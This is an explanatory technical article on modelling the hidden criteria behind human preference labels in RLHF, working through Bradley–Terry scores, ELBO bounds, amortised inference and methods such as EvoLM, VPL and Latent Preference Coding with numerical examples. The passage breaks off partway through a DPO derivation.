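# Latent evaluation criteria in preference learning and reward modelling for language models

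## What is hidden when one response is preferred to another?

Developers train language models on human comparisons as well as on text. A person reads a prompt and two responses to it and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these picks to fit a model of what people prefer, then trains the language model to score well on it. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The data normally include the prompt, the two responses and the pick, but not the standard by which the person judged. A growing group of methods tries to recover that standard by treating it as a latent variable, which is a quantity included in the model but absent from the data.

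Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Response A gives a detailed explanation: air scatters short wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones, and violet even more than blue, but sunlight contains less violet and the eye responds to it weakly. Response B is a single line stating that air scatters blue light the most, which is much shorter but wrong about violet. An annotator who chose A may have valued accuracy, detail or simply length. Even an annotator who values brevity could have chosen A if the error about violet bothered them enough.

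Some newer datasets include evidence of how evaluators chose between responses, which the usual binary datasets lack. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) pairs each label with the evaluator's retrospective account of the criteria and trade-offs behind it, and with a log of what the evaluator inspected, in what order and for how long.

### Policies, reward models, judges and rubrics

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one. To train a language model, called the policy, the developer needs a score for each response it produces, and a reward model supplies that score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

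A judge is a language model that does similar work by scoring or comparing responses according to written instructions. The textbook reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. The prompt gives no weights for these six factors, so how the judge balances them is hidden.

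A criterion is one standard by which someone judges a response, such as accuracy or brevity. A rubric is a written list of criteria for one prompt, usually with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward from a rubric with criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

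where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $s(c_k,x,y)$ the response's score on one criterion and $w_k$ that criterion's weight. A rubric generator is a language model that writes the rubric. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train a rubric generator and a policy in alternation, and divide the labour cleanly: the generator turns a question into a rubric, and a judge turns the question, the rubric and a response into a score between 0 and 1. Their complaint about ordinary reward models is that the criteria sit somewhere in the network's weights, where nobody can inspect them.

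### What one score per response leaves out

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that the scale of the learned rewards can therefore differ between users, which causes problems when training a policy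 on them.

Li and colleagues keep the formula but replace $r$ with the judge's scores. The margin is the judge's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other. Both scores lie between 0 and 1, so the margin cannot exceed 1, and the modelled probability of a preference cannot exceed about 73%, however good the rubric is.

Now suppose that 58% of annotators prefer response A about the sky. A Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score difference of about 0.3. The 58% could mean that everyone applies the same standard and finds the two responses nearly equal, or that most annotators want accuracy and clearly favour A while a large minority want brevity and just as clearly favour B. The policy should learn different things in these two cases, but the score difference is the same. This is a practical problem, since *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*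 (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates as low as about 65% between human annotators on such binary questions.

### Drawing a criterion first

A latent-variable model splits the judgement into two steps. First it draws a criterion $z$ from a prior $p(z \mid x)$, the distribution over criteria before anyone has seen the preference. Then it draws the preference given that criterion, typically by a Bradley–Terry formula with scores that depend on $z$. Nobody observes $z$, so the probability of the label is an average over everything $z$ might have been:

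$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, P(A \succ B \mid x, z).$$

This is the marginal probability of the preference. For the sky question, suppose the prior probability is 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for brevity. Suppose also that A leads by 2 points under accuracy and trails by 2 under brevity, so that A is preferred with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The marginal probability is then 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12, or about 0.58, the figure that the single score could not explain.

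The label also gives some information about the criterion. Once an annotator has marked A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of accuracy from 0.60 to 0.53/0.58, about 0.92. This updated distribution is the posterior. Shan and Shao instead call $p(z \mid x)$ a posterior because they treat the prompt as the observation. When the preference is the observation, as in *EvoLM*, that distribution is still a prior. Whether such an update can identify the criterion a person actually used is a separate question, and the 0.92 holds only if accuracy and brevity were the only candidates.

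In the formula, $z$ can be a single criterion, a vector of weights, a learned code or an entire rubric. The sum over $z$ is trivial when there are only two candidates. For vectors it becomes an integral, and for rubrics it runs over every text a language model could write, so in practice researchers maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

That bound needs a measure of how far one distribution over criteria lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

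$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average, over criteria drawn from $q$, of the log of the ratio between each criterion's probability under $q$ and its probability under $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if a criterion has positive probability under $q$ but zero probability under $p$. The move from the prior (0.60, 0.40) to the posterior (0.92, 0.08) comes to about 0.26 nats. Swapping the two gives about 0.38, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF has long used the same quantity to keep the policy's *responses* close to those of the model it started from, whereas a latent-criteria model uses it to compare distributions over *criteria*.

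### Which criteria, how weighted, and whose

"The criteria are hidden" can mean at least three things, and a method that recovers one of them may be blind to the others.

One thing a preference label hides is which criteria matter for the prompt. *Latent Preference Coding* (Gong, Guan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts mathematics, where correctness and rigour tend to matter most, with open-ended writing, where informativeness, length and variety of expression count. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset that isolates the effect of the criterion. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One completion discusses vitamin C and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s, and the other discusses sales and supply chains. The first should win under the criterion "incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data", and the second should win under a criterion about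 the economic impact on the food industry. For every pair in the dataset, changing the criterion reverses the preference in this way. Without the criterion, the nine models they tested picked the right completion between 49% and 52% of the time. With it, accuracy rose to between 68% and 93% for models not trained on the dataset, and to 98.5% for one that was.

The chance-level figure follows from the design of the dataset, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, so the experiment shows how much a criterion *can* decide rather than how much it usually does. The effect was smaller on real comparisons. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, and had GPT-4 guess a context for each from the prompt and the two responses. Adding the guess raised the accuracy of the two ordinary reward models by less than two percentage points, from about 77% to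 79%. Either the criteria were already mostly predictable from the prompt, or GPT-4 guessed them badly. The second explanation has some support, because the same models reached about 86% when GPT-4 inferred the context after seeing the user's vote, though a context inferred this way can reveal the vote.

Weights can stay hidden even when everyone knows the list of criteria. Gong and colleagues give the example of "how can I kill a Python process", which calls for much less weight on safety than "how can I kill someone", despite the similar wording. For the sky question, suppose A scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity, while B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If accuracy has weight $w$ and brevity $1-w$, A comes out ahead whenever $w$ exceeds 0.625. Apart from noise, a preference for A therefore fits a weight of 0.65 about as well as one of 0.95. A weight of zero removes a criterion, so a model of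 weights can also express which criteria matter, but only among those on the list.

Weighing two criteria in one judgement also differs from choosing one of them at random. With the earlier margins of plus and minus 2, an annotator who gives accuracy 0.6 of the weight sees a combined margin of 0.4 and picks A 60% of the time. If each judgement instead used a single criterion, with a 0.6 probability of it being accuracy, the annotator would pick A 58% of the time, and preference data would hardly distinguish the two cases. With margins of plus and minus 10, the figures would be 88% and 60%. The weighted sum is also an assumption. A reader might care about brevity only once an answer is correct, and no fixed pair of weights describes that. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that when evaluators do not combine criteria linearly, a linear model can be badly wrong about their preferences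 and which criteria matter most to them.

Preference data also hide whose criteria were applied. Poddar and colleagues consider a population in which some users want detailed responses and others want concise ones. A single reward model fitted to all of them averages the two preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found such splits in existing data. In one dataset, annotators overall strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% leaned the other way. Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes raise a response's predicted win rate among Reddit users and on Chatbot Arena, but lower it in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. As Movva and colleagues note, these are correlations between features of responses and votes, so the features may not be the reasons people voted as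 they did.

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) similarly concludes that people share no unified preference on subjective questions. The study used a language model to propose criteria that would favour each side in Arena comparisons on creative and everyday questions. This is weaker evidence, since a fluent model can probably find something to say for either response whether or not people disagree.

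Recovering individual criteria also takes different data. Poddar and colleagues' method needs several labels from the same annotator, whereas Gong and colleagues infer a mixture of factors from the prompt and leave differences between people to later work.

### From one reward function to hidden context

Early RLHF assumed that everyone's choices came from a single reward function and treated disagreement as noise. Its practitioners knew this was a simplification. Pitis and colleagues quote one early team admitting that even they found it hard to label consistently. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model. Besides the annotator's criteria, this includes who the annotator is, facts that only the annotator can see, and error.

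Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, given unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain twenty units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units per user on average, but it loses four comparisons out of five, so a chatbot trained with a reward model based on those comparisons learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it is impossible in general to tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average usefulness,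 so a better algorithm cannot fully fix the problem.

To address this, they predicted a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the response itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained on the helpfulness labels and 77% when it trained on the harmlessness labels. The share fell to 53% when the model trained on both sets without a record of which instruction each label followed. The method could therefore detect that information was missing but could not identify it. Poddar and colleagues objected that a distribution of scores does not predict what any particular user wants, and gave each user a latent vector instead. Gong and colleagues later attached latent codes to the prompt, and Li and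 colleagues made the latent variable a plain-language rubric, which a person can at least read and dispute.

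## How can a model be fitted to criteria nobody recorded?

When the latent variable is a written rubric, the marginal probability of a preference is a sum over every possible rubric, which has far too many terms to compute. The rubrics that Li and colleagues obtain after training average three criteria of about 112 characters each, or about 56 English words in total. Even if the generator had only two choices for each word, there would be about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible rubrics, and a computer that scored a million of them per second would need more than 2,000 years for one preference pair.

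Research on reasoning faces the same obstacle. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) treats the reasoning a model writes before its answer as the latent variable, so the exact probability of a correct answer is a sum over all the reasoning the model could write.

The sum over possible rubrics can be estimated by drawing a few dozen from the prior and averaging the probabilities they give. This works if a fair share of the draws explain the preference, but if only one rubric in 10,000 does, nearly every draw is wasted. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) describes this problem for hard questions, where reasoning sampled from the question alone may fail to predict the correct answer. Variational inference instead introduces a second distribution over criteria, the variational distribution $q(z)$, and replaces the sum with a lower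 bound. Training moves $q$ towards criteria that plausibly explain the preference.

### The bound, line by line

In the blue sky example, suppose the annotator may have judged by accuracy, tone or brevity, with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The annotator chose response A, the long and accurate one. An annotator who judged by accuracy would make this choice with probability 0.9, and one who judged by brevity with probability 0.2. For one who judged by tone, the probability is 0.5, because the two responses do not differ in tone.

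The marginal probability of the choice is 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.64, and its natural logarithm is −0.446. Dividing each of the three terms by 0.64 gives posterior probabilities of 0.703 for accuracy, 0.234 for tone and 0.063 for brevity.

Now write $o$ for the observed preference and treat the prompt $x$ and both responses as given. For any distribution $q$ over the criteria,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\log p(o \mid x) &= \log \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, z) \\
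&= \log \sum_z q(z)\, \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, z)}{q(z)} \\
&\ge \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{p(z \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, z)}{q(z)} \\
&= \sum_z q(z) \log p(o \mid x, z) \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the log of the marginal probability. The second multiplies and divides each term by $q(z)$, which turns the sum into an average over criteria drawn from $q$. The third applies Jensen's inequality: because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. The fourth splits the fraction into two parts. (If $q$ gives some criterion zero probability, the second line loses that term, but the lost terms are never negative, so the bound still holds.)

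The last line is the ELBO. It is the average log-probability of the preference under criteria drawn from $q$, minus the divergence of $q$ from the prior. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, traces this use of Jensen's inequality to work by Jordan and others in 1999. Gong and colleagues follow the same steps for a preference pair, then multiply the divergence by an adjustable weight.

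Three choices of $q$ give the following values for the example, in nats.

| Variational distribution | Average log-probability of the preference | KL from the prior | ELBO | KL from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | −0.583 | 0 | −0.583 | 0.136 |
| The posterior (0.703, 0.234, 0.063) | −0.337 | 0.109 | −0.446 | 0 |
| All mass on accuracy (1, 0, 0) | −0.105 | 0.693 | −0.799 | 0.352 |

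Putting all the mass on accuracy explains the choice best but gives the lowest bound, because its divergence from the prior subtracts 0.693 nats. The posterior balances fit to the choice against divergence from the prior, and its ELBO equals the log marginal probability.

That is no accident. By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid x)\,p(o \mid x,z)$ equals $p(z \mid x,o)\,p(o \mid x)$. Substituting this into the third line of the derivation gives

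$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \log p(o \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, p(z \mid x, o)\big).$$

The gap between the bound and the log marginal is the KL divergence from the variational distribution to the posterior, an identity that *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) also gives. In every row of the table, the last two columns differ by 0.446 once the sign of the ELBO is reversed. The gap is zero only when $q$ is the posterior, as *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) explains. Raising the ELBO with the model fixed therefore brings $q$ closer to the posterior. This makes the method practical, because nobody can compute the posterior over rubrics, but the ELBO needs only the prior, the probability of the preference under a given rubric, and samples from $q$.

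The ELBO subtracts the divergence from the *prior*, which is easy to confuse with the divergence from the *posterior*, the amount by which the ELBO falls short of the log marginal likelihood.

Both divergences have $q$ as their first argument, and that order matters. A distribution with all its mass on brevity, which is unlikely under the posterior, has an ELBO of −3.22. One with all its mass on accuracy has an ELBO of −0.80, even though it gives no mass to tone or brevity. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that the divergence from the prior keeps $q$ away from regions where the prior is low, but cannot make it cover all the regions where the prior is high. A good ELBO is therefore weak evidence that $q$ covers every criterion that could explain a choice.

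### One network for all the pairs

With three criteria, a researcher could fit three probabilities separately for each preference pair, but a dataset of 60,000 pairs would need 60,000 fits, and every new pair would need another. Amortised inference instead trains a single network that takes an observation and outputs a distribution over the latent variable. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) credits the idea to Gershman and Goodman (2014) and describes it as replacing an optimisation for each example with one regression problem. Training the network takes a lot of compute, but after that each pair needs only a single pass through it.

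Amortisation usually makes the approximation somewhat less accurate. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) splits the remaining divergence from the posterior into two parts. The approximation gap remains even with the best distribution of the chosen mathematical form. The amortisation gap arises because the network's output falls short of that best distribution. In the three-criterion example, $q$ can take any three probabilities that sum to 1, so the approximation gap is zero and any error comes from the network.

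*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) measured both gaps in models of images. For handwritten digits, each gap made up nearly half of the total, while for small colour photographs the amortisation gap was much larger. Using a larger network reduced the amortisation gap. These proportions may not carry over to preferences, and a larger network helps only if its input contains the necessary information.

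Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, make this precise. A network always gives the same output for the same input, so if two cases share an input but have different best distributions, no network of any size can produce both. They also prove that an ideal network exists when each observation has its own latent variable and the observations are otherwise linked only by shared parameters. A preference model that draws a new criterion for each pair has this structure, as long as the network's input is the whole observation: the prompt, both responses and the label.

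The data needed to infer a latent variable depend on the model. Poddar and colleagues attach the variable to the annotator, so their network needs several labels from the same person.

### Inferring the criteria, then refitting the model

So far only $q$ has changed, while the prior and the probability of a preference under each criterion have stayed fixed. Normally those also have parameters to learn. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm learns them by alternating two steps. The E-step computes the posterior over criteria under the current model. The M-step refits the model as though those posterior probabilities were part of the data.

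If only the prior can be adjusted and the only observation is the choice of response A, the E-step gives the three criteria posterior probabilities of 0.703, 0.234 and 0.063. The M-step makes these the new prior, which raises the marginal probability of the choice from 0.64 to 0.76. A second round raises it to 0.83. With further rounds, the prior probability of accuracy approaches 1 and the marginal probability approaches 0.9, so the model severely overfits the single label. With many pairs, the M-step sets the prior to the average of all their posteriors, so each label has little influence. The M-step can also refit the part of the model that applies a criterion, such as a reward model that takes the latent vector as an input or a judge that follows a rubric.

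The E-step closes the gap between the ELBO and the log probability of the data, and the M-step then raises the ELBO with $q$ fixed. When both steps are exact, a round of EM never lowers the probability of the data. But exact EM assumes that the posterior is computable, as *Variational Inference* points out, and for rubrics it is not. An amortised network can approximate the E-step instead. In Margossian and Blei's description of the variational autoencoder, the best-known model of this kind, the encoder performs the E-step and fitting the rest of the model is the M-step. An approximate E-step weakens the guarantee, because if it leaves a gap, the next M-step can raise the ELBO while the probability of the data falls.

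Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, interpret their alternating updates of a rubric generator and a judge as a form of expectation-maximization (EM). *EvoLM* has no corresponding M-step, because its judge is frozen and its prior is the base model's distribution over rubrics. The log marginal for any given preference pair is therefore constant, and updating the rubric generator can tighten the lower bound on it but cannot change its value.

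### What the variational distribution can depend on

In the derivation, $q$ can be any distribution. It could depend on the prompt, the responses and the label, or on the prompt alone. The inequality holds in every case, but the choice of $q$ affects the size of the gap and what the trained network can be used for.

A network that takes the pair and its label as input can in principle match every posterior, but it can't be used on a new prompt, which has no label and may have no pair of responses. Gong and colleagues therefore train two networks. The posterior network takes the preferred response first and the other second, so the order conveys the label. The prior network takes only the prompt. The KL divergence in the ELBO penalises differences between their outputs, which trains the prior network to predict from the prompt what the posterior network infers from the choice. Early in training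 the policy relies mainly on the posterior network's output, then gradually shifts to that of the prior network, the only one used after training.

The two works on reasoning use the same arrangement. During training, the variational distribution has access to the correct answer, which *Variational Reasoning* supplies as a hint after the question. After training, the model must reason from the question alone. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) makes a similar division without an ELBO. A language model proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred response from the other, the method merges these proposals into a shared bank, and a selector picks criteria from the bank according to the prompt.

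A network given the label can also output a criterion that identifies the winner but explains little about why anyone preferred it. For the sky question, where A won, it could output "mentions violet light". Penalizing divergence from the prior discourages this, since a prior based only on the prompt would rarely produce such a criterion.

The other option is to condition the variational distribution only on the prompt from the start. It can then be used on new prompts, but it must give the same probabilities over criteria for every preference pair that shares a prompt. Consider one prompt with two preference pairs and two criteria, accuracy and brevity, each with prior probability 0.5. In the first pair, the observed preference has probability 0.9 under accuracy and 0.2 under brevity. In the second pair, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. The posterior for the first pair is 0.82 for accuracy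 and 0.18 for brevity, and the reverse for the second.

A distribution that depends only on the prompt must be the same for both pairs. The best choice is 0.5 for each criterion, which is the prior. The ELBO is then −0.857 for each pair, 0.26 nats below the log marginal of −0.598. Using the first pair's posterior for both would close the gap on that pair but lower the average ELBO to −1.08. More computing power or a better optimiser would not help, because the network receives the same input for both pairs.

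The general solution, for $n$ equally weighted pairs with the same prompt, is

$$q^*(z \mid x) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(o_i \mid x, z)\Big),$$

where $o_i$ is the preference observed on pair $i$. This is the geometric mean of the posteriors, rescaled to sum to 1. It differs from the ordinary average, and the difference matters because a criterion that fails badly on one pair loses most of its weight even if it explains another pair perfectly.

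This favours criteria that separate the responses little or not at all. In the two-pair example, a third criterion, tone, that never separates the responses would give each choice a probability of 0.5. With all three priors at one third, tone is not the most probable criterion on either pair, yet the best prompt-only distribution gives it 0.37 and the other two 0.31 each. If accuracy and brevity each gave 0.99 on one pair and 0.01 on the other, instead of 0.9 and 0.2, each would explain one of the choices almost perfectly. Tone would still receive 0.72, although its posterior on each pair would be only a third.

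*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) reports a similar effect in models of sequences. When the variational distribution depended on only part of the relevant data, the best such distribution could be a narrow peak that was far from the likely values and overlapped little with the true posteriors.

### The prompt-only bound in *EvoLM*

Li and colleagues chose a prompt-only variational distribution for their rubrics. With $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the rubric, $\rho_\phi$ for the trained generator and $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, the bound in their equation 5 is

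$$\log p(o \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(o \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\phi(z \mid x) \,\|\, \rho_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\big).$$

The left side of the published inequality is the log-probability of the two responses, $\log p(a^+, a^- \mid q)$, where $q$ is the question. This needs a small correction: for the inequality to hold in general, the left side must be the log-probability of the preference, given the two responses. Under the paper's own model, the published version also includes how likely the policy was to write those responses, and the right side has no matching terms. The missing terms do not depend on the rubric, so training is unaffected.

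A more substantial difficulty is that the generator receives only the question, while the posterior it is meant to approximate also depends on both responses and on which one won. Li and colleagues write this posterior as $p(r \mid a^+, a^-, q)$, where $r$ is the rubric. They state that maximising the ELBO brings the generator close to the true posterior, but a question with several response pairs has several posteriors, and the generator can only approach their geometric mean. If each question appeared with just one pair, a large enough network could memorise the posterior for each. But the conflict would return on new questions, where the generator could rely only on what similar questions had in common.

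The loss from this compromise is smaller in *EvoLM* than in the two-pair example, because the judge's bounded scores keep the probability of any preference between about 0.27 and 0.73, whatever the rubric. The ratio of those two limits is $e$, about 2.7, so one preference can change the relative odds of two rubrics by at most that factor. For two opposed rubrics with equal priors, the loss cannot exceed 0.12 nats. The bounded scores also keep the exact posterior for any one pair close to the base model's distribution, so even a generator that matched it perfectly would produce only modestly different rubrics. In practice, Li and colleagues give the divergence a weight far below 1, which lets the generator move further from the base model.

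The conflict disappears if one latent rubric governs every preference pair with the same prompt. Li and colleagues instead introduce a separate rubric for each pair. With a shared rubric, accuracy gives the two preferences in the two-pair example a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and so does brevity. The posterior given both preferences is therefore 0.5 for each criterion, which a prompt-only distribution matches exactly. The bound also changes, because the divergence now counts once per prompt rather than once per pair.

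This shared-rubric model fits the example less well. It gives the two preferences a joint probability of 0.18, compared with 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, when each pair can have its own criterion. The poorer fit would be a serious objection if the labels came from annotators with different standards. It matters less in *EvoLM*, where the preference pairs come from the policy's own outputs, for instance by treating a later response as better than an earlier one. A shared rubric also suits how Li and colleagues train the policy, since the judge scores all eight responses sampled for a prompt under the same rubric.

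## How are criteria learned as weights, vectors or codes?

Computing the ELBO requires samples from the variational distribution. Training that distribution also requires knowing how to change its parameters to raise the ELBO. Sampling makes this difficult because a drawn value, such as 1.3, doesn't show what the value would have been if the mean were slightly higher. When the latent variable is a number or a list of numbers, rewriting the sampling step solves this problem.

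### Gradients through a random draw

Let a single number $z$ measure how far an annotator puts accuracy before brevity, and let $q$ be a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Instead of drawing $z$ directly, draw noise $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and compute

$$z = \mu + s\,\epsilon.$$

The result has the same distribution, but all the randomness now comes from $\epsilon$, which does not depend on the parameters. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $z$ by 0.01, and raising $s$ by 0.01 changes $z$ by $0.01\,\epsilon$. This method, called reparameterisation, lets the gradient pass through the sample as it does through any other arithmetic in a neural network.

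For the sky question, take $\mu = 0.5$, $s = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 1$, so that $z = 1.3$, and let the score difference in favour of the accurate response A equal $z$. The model then gives the observed choice of A a probability of 0.79, and the log-probability rises by 0.21 per unit of $\mu$. The other part of the ELBO is the divergence from the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior it has a simple formula,

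$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 2\log s - 1\big),$$

which gives 0.17 here and rises by 0.5 per unit of $\mu$. Since 0.5 exceeds 0.21, the update moves $\mu$ back towards zero: one label does not justify a mean this far from the prior. A different $\epsilon$ would give a different estimate, but the net slope is still negative when averaged over the noise, at about −0.11. Models of this kind often take a single draw per example and rely on thousands of updates to average the noise out.

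### A vector for each user

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, represents each user's preferences as a latent vector $z$, inferred from response pairs the user has labelled. A language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. For each labelled pair, a small network combines the two embeddings and the label. An attention layer then merges the results for all the user's pairs to produce the mean and variance of a Gaussian over $z$. The vector has 512 entries when the language model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is Llama 2 7B. To score a new response, a second network takes the response's embedding, joined to a sample from this Gaussian, and outputs the reward.

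Write $D_h$ for the labelled pairs from user $h$ that the encoder receives, and $o$ for a preference of the same user that the model has to predict. Training maximises the average, over users and preferences, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log p(o \mid x, z)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is a valid lower bound for each label taken separately. But all $n$ of a user's labels share one vector, so the divergence should count only once per user, as with a shared rubric, which corresponds to $\beta = 1/n$. This is a good reason to set $\beta$ below 1 for users with many labels.

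Poddar and colleagues went much further, listing $\beta$ as 0.0001 for one language dataset and 0 for the other. When $\beta$ is 0, the objective no longer pulls the vectors towards the prior and is no longer an ELBO. Fitting the labels usually favours a narrow Gaussian, so the variance also stops being a reliable measure of how uncertain the model should be about a user. The main language results therefore come from a reward model that adds noise to a learned user vector, with little variational inference in the strict sense.

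Those results use simulated users. One dataset, Pets, has two groups of users who agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. The other, UltraFeedback-P, is built from UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4 scored the responses for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and each simulated user prefers whichever response scored higher on one of these attributes. With two users, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, VPL predicted about 75% of preferences correctly using GPT-2, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model managed 50%. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 76% and 47%, from a single run. With four users, one per attribute, the GPT-2 figures were 61% and 53%.

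Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed, so any model that ignores the user must score 50%. This filter also makes it easy for the encoder to identify the user. The labelled pairs that describe a user come from a fixed set of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, and because the two users disagree on all of them, one clean label is enough to tell the users apart. With Llama 2, an encoder could pass the test by memorising 16 answers. In the four-user version, a given pair may not distinguish between two of the users, and the advantage over the baseline was much smaller.

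Two further checks are more reassuring. When all the labels came from one simulated user who cared about honesty, VPL reached 77.2% and the ordinary model 77.0%, so VPL's added components did no harm. Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the labels describing the user. VPL stayed ahead of the baselines when a quarter were flipped, and dropped to the ordinary model's level when half were flipped, because the labels then carry no information about the user.

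VPL trained reward models for language but trained policies only in simulated robotics, where differences in reward scale between users caused problems. To address this, it replaced each raw score with the average probability that the outcome would be preferred to a sample of alternatives, given the user's $z$. This average is a Borda count for one user and always lies between 0 and 1. The robotics experiments also used the Gaussian to choose questions. For each candidate set of questions, the method calculates how much the answers would narrow down $z$, then asks the most informative set. With half as many questions, this matched the performance of random selection.

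Real people are harder to model. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested VPL on users of Chatbot Arena and of PRISM, a dataset of opinionated conversations with participants from many countries. VPL predicted 55% to 57% of preferences on Chatbot Arena, with a reported margin of error of nearly 6 points, and 58% on PRISM, with a margin under 2. Language models of the same sizes, acting as judges with no information about the user, scored about 54% and 52%. Part of VPL's lead may come from fine-tuning on these datasets rather than from the user vector, since the judges were not fine-tuned on them.

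These figures are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five judge models disagreed strongly for the benchmark, and the median Chatbot Arena user supplied just seven pairs. Still, they are far below 75%. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that on UltraFeedback-P itself, VPL's vectors for different types of user merged into one cluster, a failure known as posterior collapse.

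### DPO, and a codebook for prompts

In Latent Preference Coding (LPC), Gong and colleagues instead attach the latent variable to the prompt, and it acts directly on the policy. LPC builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Ordinary RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $b$ for the weight of that penalty. (Papers on DPO call it β, but it concerns responses rather than criteria.) The best policy has a known form,

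$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/b\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = b \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + b \log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other, the loss becomes

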